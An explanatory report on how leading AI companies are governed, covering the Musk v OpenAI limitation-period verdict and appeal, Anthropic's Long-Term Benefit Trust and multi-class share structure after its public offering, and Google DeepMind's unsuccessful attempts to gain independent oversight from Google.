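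To succeed in his claim against Microsoft, Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of a breach of duty, rather than suspected one, and gave substantial help. His best evidence was an email that Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote in 2018 after Altman described a planned commercial venture: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Musk also had notes of an October 2020 Microsoft meeting in which executives discussed not wanting to "get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI.

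Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk. OpenAI had also promised, in each of its main contracts with Microsoft, that the deal would not break an obligation to anyone else. The judge thought a jury could find for either side.

This kind of claim puts any strategic partner of a charity at risk, because the more the charity tells the partner about a change of purpose, the harder it is for the partner to deny knowing about it. A right to notice or consultation can therefore increase a partner's legal exposure as well as its influence.

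### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Both sides had accepted an advisory jury on every claim and a separate phase on remedies, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026). An advisory jury gives an opinion, but the decision belongs to the judge, who normally decides claims of this kind alone.

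Law360 reported that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the parties from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length, and would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. She said the case concerned an alleged breach of trust, not whether AI would harm humanity. These restrictions kept the trial manageable but limited what the jury heard about safety, which OpenAI's founders had agreed should be "a first-class requirement".

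Jurors heard former directors describe what Altman had told them and Satya Nadella describe Microsoft's role, but they did not have to decide whom to believe. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the verdict form began with whether Musk had sued in time. According to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*, the form's instructions were to skip the remaining questions if both of his claims against OpenAI were too late.

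The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that they were. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim for breach of trust, as Local News Matters explained. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. She confirmed this in a written order on 20 May.

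### How the time limit worked

A limitation period is the time within which someone must sue. The jury had to apply it in four steps:

1. *Find the length of the period.* It was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to an article by FindLaw on the verdict.
2. *Count back from the date of the lawsuit.* Musk sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. For Microsoft, which he added to the case later, the date was November 2021. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists all three.
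3. *Decide when the period began.* Under California's discovery rule, it begins when the claimant learns the relevant facts or has reason to discover them, even if the events happened earlier.
4. *Compare the dates.* If Musk knew or should have known the facts before the cut-off date, his claim was too late even if everything he alleged was true.

Musk said he had realised what was happening only when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, agreed in January 2023. OpenAI argued that he had known enough years earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either, but after the press covered the announcement, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially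 captured by Microsoft".

Musk replied that he had known about the subsidiary but not how much of the charity it had absorbed. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", but they could receive more than $250 billion before the charity got a share. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this or about the transfer of nearly all the charity's assets.

This was a reasonable argument about what Musk actually knew, but what he had reason to discover also mattered legally. Someone who believes that Microsoft has captured a charity he funded has good reason to investigate. His September 2020 post came almost a year before the earliest cut-off date, so the jury's answer is not surprising.

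The rule is still hard on donors when a charity changes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the charity controlled the new subsidiary and that investors' profits were capped. If he waited until the change was more obvious, a court could find that he should have noticed it earlier. The attorney general has more time, because section 12596 of California's Government Code generally allows ten years for lawsuits to enforce a charitable trust.

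### What nobody decided

Because the jury stopped at the question of timing, neither it nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. They also did not decide whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman had breached one, whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly, or whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI or knowingly helped.

OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence also remained unresolved. Under this doctrine, a court can refuse to help a claimant who has acted improperly in the same matter. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to hire away its staff to build a rival business.

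*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) describes the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The verdict does not support Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders stole a charity, nor does it show that they were faithful to its mission. It should not prevent an attorney general from raising the same questions in a new case.

### A competitor's weapon or a gap in enforcement

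William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the lawsuit "an after-the-fact contrivance by a competitor", according to *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, askhoma's copy of a WIRED report. Musk founded a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI through either a majority stake in a for-profit company or a merger with Tesla, but the other founders refused. In February 2025, while he was asking the court to block the restructuring, he and other investors offered $97.5 billion for OpenAI's assets, Piedmont Exedra reported.

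OpenAI has countersued Musk over an alleged campaign of harassment that it says includes this "sham bid". The judge let that claim go ahead, according to Arab News' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*. During the trial she called the case "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building the kind of for-profit AI company he said was dangerous.

Musk's motives are a good reason to distrust his account of events, but they are weaker evidence of whether the charity kept to its purpose, since a competitor can be right about a breach. Gonzalez Rogers questioned his motives throughout the trial but said afterwards that the issue had been important enough to go to trial.

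Murray and Andhov argue that the result shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits. Few people can meet the requirements Musk faced. A claimant must have made a large gift with provable conditions, have enough money for years of litigation, and know enough about the charity to sue early. The people most likely to meet all three requirements are wealthy founders, who may also want to control the charity or compete with it.

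The attorneys general had actively supervised OpenAI, but once they decided not to oppose the recapitalisation, hardly anyone else could ask a court whether OpenAI had respected its purpose since 2019. They had also negotiated largely in private, whereas Musk's case made public Brockman's notes, Microsoft's messages about OpenAI's new directors, and former directors' evidence under oath. Campaigners then used some of this material to urge California's attorney general to reconsider. Even an unsuccessful private lawsuit can therefore help public enforcement, although suing is an expensive way to obtain documents.

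Both readings of the lawsuit are plausible, and they support the same reform. California could let a wider group sue, such as former directors or established public-interest organisations, if a judge first checked that the claim was serious and that the claimant had nothing to gain from harming the charity. Until then, anyone who is not a major donor or an insider can realistically rely only on an attorney general to enforce the charity's purpose.

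### The appeal

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He called the result a "calendar technicality". But a party usually cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and part of this one is unfinished. Gonzalez Rogers reserved a second phase for claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, and for OpenAI's counterclaims.

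On 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal at once. When lawyers reviewed the case in Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), some time after 10 August, she had not entered it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal that summer concerns a different lawsuit, over trade secrets.

If Musk appeals, he will have to overcome the judge's findings of fact, which appeals courts rarely overturn. Goldman reported that Gonzalez Rogers had hinted at this difficulty herself. The jury's opinion will not add formal weight to her decision, because advisory verdicts have "no standing" with a reviewing court, according to the law professor Shari Diamond, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Musk would do better to argue that the judge made a legal mistake, for example about when the limitation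 period begins if a charity changes in stages. Even if he won on that point, he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI had breached it.

The parties may settle first. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate every claim without a final judgment. A settlement could end the charity claims without an appeal, but it would be a private agreement between Musk and the defendants and would not take away an attorney general's right to sue on the public's behalf.

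## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and investors without votes

Anthropic was never a charity, so neither an attorney general nor a donor can enforce its mission as a charitable purpose. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders knew the arrangement mainly from the company's own summaries until October 2026, when Anthropic described it in a prospectus for a public share sale. The prospectus confirmed that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest backers, generally have no vote. It also described a single share that gives the seven co-founders more votes than all the public's shares combined.

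### How the Trust gained its seats

Anthropic created a special class of stock called Class T when it closed a funding round in 2023, and the Trust has held all of it since. The company's outside lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that this stock lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that the trustees could elect one of five directors in late 2023 and would eventually elect three. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them.

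The trustees were slow to fill those seats. In early October 2026 they had three directors in place: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment in April gave the Trust's directors a majority for the first time. The majority lasted only a few weeks, because Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

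The other three directors at that time were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. Since the share offering, stockholders as a whole elect these three directors, which in practice means the founders elect them.

The prospectus also requires the board's nominating committee to consent before one of the Trust's four directors can join the board or be removed. The trustees nominate this director, who could break a tie on the board, and elect the other three outright. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press report, says the founders will probably control the committee. Daniela Amodei is on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

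Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its directors, UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reported. The Trust's power over the board therefore helps to explain how an executive can sit on a committee that may reject the Trust's nominee. The Trust elects four of seven directors, but it controls only three of those seats without anyone else's agreement.

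### The trustees

The Trust has five seats for trustees and had filled four by late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.

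Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors after consulting Anthropic. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

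### What the trustees hear, and when Anthropic asks them

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus. They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

Anthropic must notify the Trust before taking certain actions. In the company's charter, loops identified two such actions: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees cannot block these actions and can respond only through the directors they elect.

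Some accounts say that the Trust also gets notice of model launches. The charter's two triggers do not clearly cover launches, because a company can launch a model without transferring it. Customers use Claude on computers that Anthropic or its partners run, and never receive the model itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, supports the claim better. Under the October 2024 version, when executives decided that a model with potentially dangerous capabilities was safe enough to deploy, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before deploying it.

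The same version of the policy required consultation only on changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed these changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. The trustees therefore had a say in the general safety rules but were only notified of how executives applied them to a particular model. This was a sensible division for five part-time trustees, provided that they saw drafts early enough to change them.

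By 2026 the Trust also had a role in checking Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. *The Filing*, a blog post (thesythesis.ai, 2026), reports that the trustees receive safety briefings, can request an outside review of these reports, and approve the reviewers. Their approval of reviewers is a narrow consent right. It lets them reject a lenient reviewer, but this right does not let them stop Anthropic from releasing a model that the reviewer thinks is unsafe.

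It is less clear who at Anthropic must approve a model release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's Trust has much less power than that committee over any single model, though it has more over who sits on the board.

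### Five classes of share

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026. In September it asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it in November. The table shows the resulting share classes and draws mainly on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

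| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust: one share | Elects and removes most directors; generally nothing else | None | No expiry date |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders: one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
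| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes | Does not convert |
| N | Mainly strategic partners; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Special matters only | None | When the holder joins a competitor, or when Class F ends |

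The founders hold the 50.1% as a group. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Public investors would normally decide an outcome only in that case. With seven founders voting yes or no, a tie is possible only if someone abstains or leaves.

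The founders' share of the vote does not fall when the company issues new stock or when they give shares away. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still keep that share of the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the amended prospectus, reports that each founder owned between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares on 30 September. Together they owned about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company, and those shares carry votes on top of the 50.1%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

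In his review of the prospectus on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that employees hold Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who plan to give away most of their stock therefore have more say on the special matters than those who plan to keep it all, who have little. The most important of these matters is the future of the Trust.

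Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote or the election of directors. Investors still paid more than the $70 to $78 a share estimated in the November amendment. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 on 18 November, raising $81.3 billion. The banks that managed the sale received an option to buy up to 147 million more, which would bring the total to $93.5 billion. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

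### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google are strategic partners of Anthropic, as Microsoft is of OpenAI, but their Class N shares do not give them the kind of veto Microsoft once had over OpenAI's structure. Delaware law gives Class N holders a vote in only a few cases, most importantly on a charter amendment that would harm their class in particular.

Investors without votes have influence through contracts. Rijo found that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity, but the exact targets are blacked out. Other suppliers also lend to Anthropic. The chip maker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes pay 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

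Anthropic has also promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. These commitments tie Anthropic to both companies, which would also lose a great deal if the relationship failed. Because it has two large suppliers, Anthropic depends less on either than OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023.

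Amazon or Google may also have a right to advance notice, which Federal Trade Commission staff found in at least one cloud partnership. They are less likely to have a contractual veto over the choice of chief executive. Anthropic would probably not have redacted such a veto, because securities rules let a company leave out only what is not material to investors.

### Who can end the Trust's powers

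The Trust's original terms let a large enough majority of stockholders change its powers (85% according to some reports, though this is unconfirmed). A critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (June 2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but pointed to this "kill switch" in investors' hands.

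Outsiders could not check the terms because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust. After finding no override in the company's charter, loops inferred that it must be in that agreement. Anthropic later filed the agreement with its prospectus.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the Trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom NPR interviewed, and Mowshowitz both describe an alliance of founders and employees. This suggests that the employees' Class E votes count toward the majority, because the founders would not need anyone else's votes if their 50.1% counted in full.

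If the earlier threshold was 85%, the new rule makes it harder for investors to end the Trust but easier for the founders to do so together. Under the old rule, stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could have blocked an attempt to end it, and the founders would have had no say beyond the votes their shares carried. However many shares they own, Amazon, Google and public shareholders now need all seven founders' agreement to end the Trust. If all seven agree, they need far less support from other stockholders than an 85% threshold would have required.

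The founders' power will eventually lapse, because Class F ends when too few of them remain, while Class T has no such limit. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will then run Anthropic, although he expects this only after the company has built the most consequential AI systems.

### A worked example: dismissing the chief executive

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she thought a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

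Suppose that most of Anthropic's directors lose confidence in Dario Amodei and want to dismiss him as chief executive.

#### Who votes

The Trust elects directors, but only the directors vote on board decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee, even once it had all its board seats. The 2026 prospectus keeps this limit, according to NDTV Profit.

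Under Delaware's default rules, four of the seven directors are a quorum, and if all seven attend, four votes are enough to pass a decision. Unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws set stricter rules, the Trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei even if he, his sister and Razavi all voted against it.

The result could be different with the fourth Trust seat empty, as it was in October. The three remaining Trust-elected directors would not be a quorum, so the other three could prevent a vote by staying away. If all six attended and split evenly, the motion would fail. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, but not when he had a conflict of interest, as he would here.

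The fourth seat is also the one that needs the nominating committee's consent. The founders' influence on that committee would matter most when the committee decided whether to accept a nominee who might later vote against the chief executive, long before any dispute arose.

#### Who must be told

The Amodeis are directors, so they are entitled to notice of board meetings, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. The other directors could still raise a matter without warning them. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), which also concerned a dismissed chief executive, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors need not announce in advance what they will discuss at a regular meeting.

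No known rule requires Anthropic to notify the Trust of a change of chief executive. The directors elected by the Trust might tell the trustees informally, but the trustees could also learn of a dismissal from the news. This gap is strange because the trustees are the people best placed to reverse a dismissal.

As a listed company, Anthropic would have four business days under American securities rules to report that its chief executive had left. The rules also generally prohibit a listed company from giving important news to selected shareholders first unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic's directors could still tell Amazon the night before the announcement, but they would need that agreement first, and Amazon would have to stop trading Anthropic's shares until the news was public.

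#### Whether Amazon or Google could object

Investors without votes could complain about a board decision, but they could not vote against it or replace the directors who made it. If the board ignored an investor's contractual right to notice, the investor would probably have only a claim for damages. The investor could also sue as a stockholder, but would have to overcome the business judgment rule.

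Amazon and Google have less commercial leverage over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised another $81 billion from the public, so withholding money would not endanger it soon. Withholding computing power would be more serious, though Amazon and Google would be putting their own contracts at risk. If customers left after the dismissal and revenue missed the targets, Anthropic could lose some of Google's funding under the existing terms, even if Google made no threat.

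#### Whether the Trust could reverse it

If Dario Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, the trustees could reverse the decision faster than anyone else. They can remove three of the directors they elected and elect replacements without asking the nominating committee. Amodei would still be on the board, so three new directors who wanted him back would form a majority with him and Daniela Amodei.

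The trustees would find it harder to remove this chief executive over their directors' opposition than to save him from dismissal. Three new directors would still need a fourth vote, and the trustees cannot replace the holder of the fourth Trust seat without the committee's consent.

#### Whether the founders could reverse it

If the trustees supported the dismissal, the founders could not undo it by an ordinary vote. Their Class F share lets them elect three directors, who would still be outnumbered by the Trust's four. The founders would have to end the Trust's powers first and then elect a board that would reinstate Amodei. All seven founders would have to agree to that, so any co-founder who sided with the directors could block it. Amodei would have a vote if he was still a member of the founders' company.

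They would also need support from other voting shareholders, probably including employees. Delaware law normally requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholders' meeting, and a listed company must also prepare documents for the meeting. By contrast, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft brought Altman back in four days without any vote.

Anthropic's employees could make the same threat to resign, but they would lose more by carrying it out. An employee who joined a competitor would forfeit Class E stock, and with it a vote on whether to keep the Trust. Staff who wanted Amodei back would have good reason to stay until that vote. They could still stop work or threaten to leave later, and the directors would have to take this as seriously as OpenAI's directors did.

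Hadfield's answer has held up better than Israel's. A majority of Anthropic's directors could dismiss the chief executive without warning him, his sister, Amazon or Google. But unlike OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic has a body outside the board with the legal power to replace most of the directors who did so. If the directors told the trustees a day before the dismissal, the trustees could ask for their reasons and decide whether to support them, which would make a public struggle less likely.

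### Criticisms of the Trust

The easiest criticism to verify is that appointments have been slow. In the three years before the prospectus, the Trust's directors were a majority of the board for only a few weeks, and in October both the board and the Trust had an empty seat. Anthropic can fairly answer that it always meant the Trust's powers to grow in stages, and that few people are qualified, willing and free of financial ties to the AI industry. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. But the board seat was vacant for at least four months, which is a long time when it determines whether the Trust has a majority, and the trustees left it empty while the company prepared the largest share offering in history. The nominating committee must now agree to one of the Trust's directors, so a disagreement could keep that seat empty for longer.

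Mowshowitz instead complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four current trustees have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Some earlier trustees were, including Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. He was a trustee in 2023 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

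One reply is that trustees choose directors and do not assess models, so they need good judgement about people more than technical knowledge. Stubbs has spent years assessing technical risks for the government, and the Trust can call in outside reviewers. This reply is persuasive for routine oversight, but less so when executives and reviewers disagree about whether a model is safe, because the trustees must then decide whether their directors are asking the right questions. None of the trustees' three directors in October was an AI safety specialist either, although the board has a safety and risk committee.

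The override worries legal scholars more. Tallarita gave NPR the example of a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests. The founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights", he said. They would have a strong financial reason to do so. NPR reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion and that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together held shares worth an estimated $232 billion.

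Such an alliance is harder to form because one founder can prevent it and all seven have promised to give away most of their wealth. The employees with the most Class E votes have also pledged the most to charity, so they would personally gain less from a higher share price. Some override is also defensible, since trustees can make mistakes or misuse their position. But a founder who has pledged 80% of $20 billion still keeps $4 billion, and people who plan to donate their shares may want those shares to be worth as much as possible. The override can also have an effect without being used, because trustees may avoid a fight they expect to lose.

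The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public investors would have "zero voice" in running the company and must trust the founders to do the right thing. But concentrated voting power is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors also knew the terms before they bought. Their lack of votes is partly deliberate, because a board that shareholders could replace would find it harder to delay a profitable model. The founders' votes serve that purpose less clearly, since founders can want growth as much as any investor.

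The criticism that the trustees are accountable to very few people is harder to answer. They choose their own successors and act for the benefit of humanity, which cannot sue them. Under the 2023 terms, the company could enforce the Trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Stockholders are more likely to sue the trustees for costing the company money than for being too lenient about safety. The aims the trustees are supposed to uphold are also vague. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación, experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

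Giving outsiders more power over the trustees would make the trustees less independent, and investors would have the most interest in using that power. One-year terms provide a modest check, because the other trustees can decline to re-elect someone who performs badly. Otherwise, the people who can overrule the trustees are the founders and employees of the company that the Trust is meant to oversee. Anthropic could make the trustees more accountable without giving anyone a new veto by having them publish their reasons when they appoint or remove a director. They could also report each year on what the company told them, what it asked them and whether it followed their advice.

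## Google DeepMind: a laboratory that sought independent oversight from its owner

Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, but it owns all of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. For about seven years after Google bought it, DeepMind's leaders sought an irrevocable say over their most powerful technology. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement, and Google later merged the laboratory with its own AI researchers.

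The evidence for this history is weaker than for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Lawsuits and a prospectus made many of those companies' terms public, but neither Google nor DeepMind has published the terms of the sale or the later proposals. Most of the details come from journalists and authors who relied on unnamed insiders.

### The promises of 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. *Book Review*, a Substack review of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, says Google accepted conditions that included a degree of independence for the laboratory. The Information reported at the time that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board. A decade later, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that Google had promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes.

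Hal Hodson gave the most detailed account of the ethics terms in a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*. He described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which, according to his source, gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If that is right, DeepMind had obtained, on paper, something like the AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft.

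Google never named the board's members. Another of Hodson's sources said that DeepMind's three founders sat on it. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted the board's first meeting at his company SpaceX in 2015 and came away thinking the board was worthless, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. Musk helped found OpenAI later that year.

Even a strongly worded agreement would have been hard to enforce. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties, Google could have cancelled it after the sale closed, because it then controlled both. The founders could have enforced it only if they were also parties, and even then they would have had to sue their employer.

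### Seeking a separate legal status

The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal form. The main source is a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Among other ideas, the founders proposed a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they also suggested a partial spin-out. Later books describe a proposed board made up of DeepMind representatives, Google representatives and independent members.

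On a mixed board of that kind, the independent members could have cast the deciding votes whenever Google and the laboratory disagreed. Google would then have been paying for research it did not control, much as Microsoft did at OpenAI. According to The Verge, quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, Google replied that the nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. The laboratory's accounts support the point about money, showing that in 2019 a Google company wrote off about £1.1 billion it had lent to DeepMind.

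In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. According to Slashdot's excerpt, he said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had wanted people outside Google to share control.

The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the research, the computers and the company's name. OpenAI's staff could make a much stronger threat to resign in November 2023, because Microsoft had offered to hire them and already had a licence to the technology.

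### From subsidiary to division

The evidence for the later changes is stronger, because Google announced them itself. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said the combination would "significantly accelerate our progress", as *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* reported. Hassabis led the new Google DeepMind and gained influence over Google's main AI products, but the laboratory lost most of its separation from the rest of the company.

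In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) set out the new roles in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to Nusca (2026) in *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind*. Hassabis told staff that he was changing jobs because AGI was close, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

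No charity, trust or outside investor is known to have had a right to advance notice of this change of leadership at one of the world's leading AI laboratories. The title of chairman does not show that Hassabis kept control. The chair of a company's board leads the people who can dismiss its chief executive, but Google DeepMind's chief answers to Pichai.

### Why a subsidiary's board cannot hold out

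DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) shows that the laboratory still has its own registered British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, with its own directors. The directors could vote against something Google wanted, but British company law gives a sole owner several ways to override them.

Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority, whatever the director's contract says. The director can argue against removal at the meeting and may be owed compensation, but cannot stop the vote. If a company has only one shareholder, that shareholder decides alone. Directors also have a weak legal basis for resisting shareholders, since section 172 normally requires them to promote the company's success for the shareholders' benefit.

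DeepMind's founders could not have protected a public mission from Google by writing it into the company's articles, its basic rules, and making those rules very hard to change. Section 22 allows even specially protected articles to be changed if all the shareholders agree, so Google, as the sole shareholder, could have changed them on its own.

Delaware law leads to the same result. In *Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the interests of the parent and its stockholders. Directors in either place can still refuse to break the law, and they must consider creditors' interests if the company is insolvent. Otherwise they can argue with the parent and delay its plans, but they cannot stop it if it insists.

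To resist its owner, a laboratory needs someone outside the owner's control to hold a right that the owner cannot cancel. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust both have such a right, through special shares that elect directors. An independent trust holding a single share with a similar right could have protected DeepMind without making it a nonprofit, but after 2014 only Google could agree to issue that share.

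### What an internal review council can do

After the merger, Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by its own executives, which checked projects against Google's published AI Principles. Legg led a separate council on the risks of AGI. Internal councils like these have advantages over outside overseers, because their members can see unreleased work, understand it and ask for more tests while a project is still at a formative stage. They can easily meet the Gunning criteria for proper consultation. But they cannot overrule the executives who appoint them, and outsiders seldom learn what they advised or whether anyone followed it.

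The company can also reorganise its reviewers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving a team of about 90 people working on responsible AI from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify dangers in new models. OpenAI's charity must tell California's attorney general before it makes material changes to its safety committee's authority, but Google has made no comparable agreement about this team.

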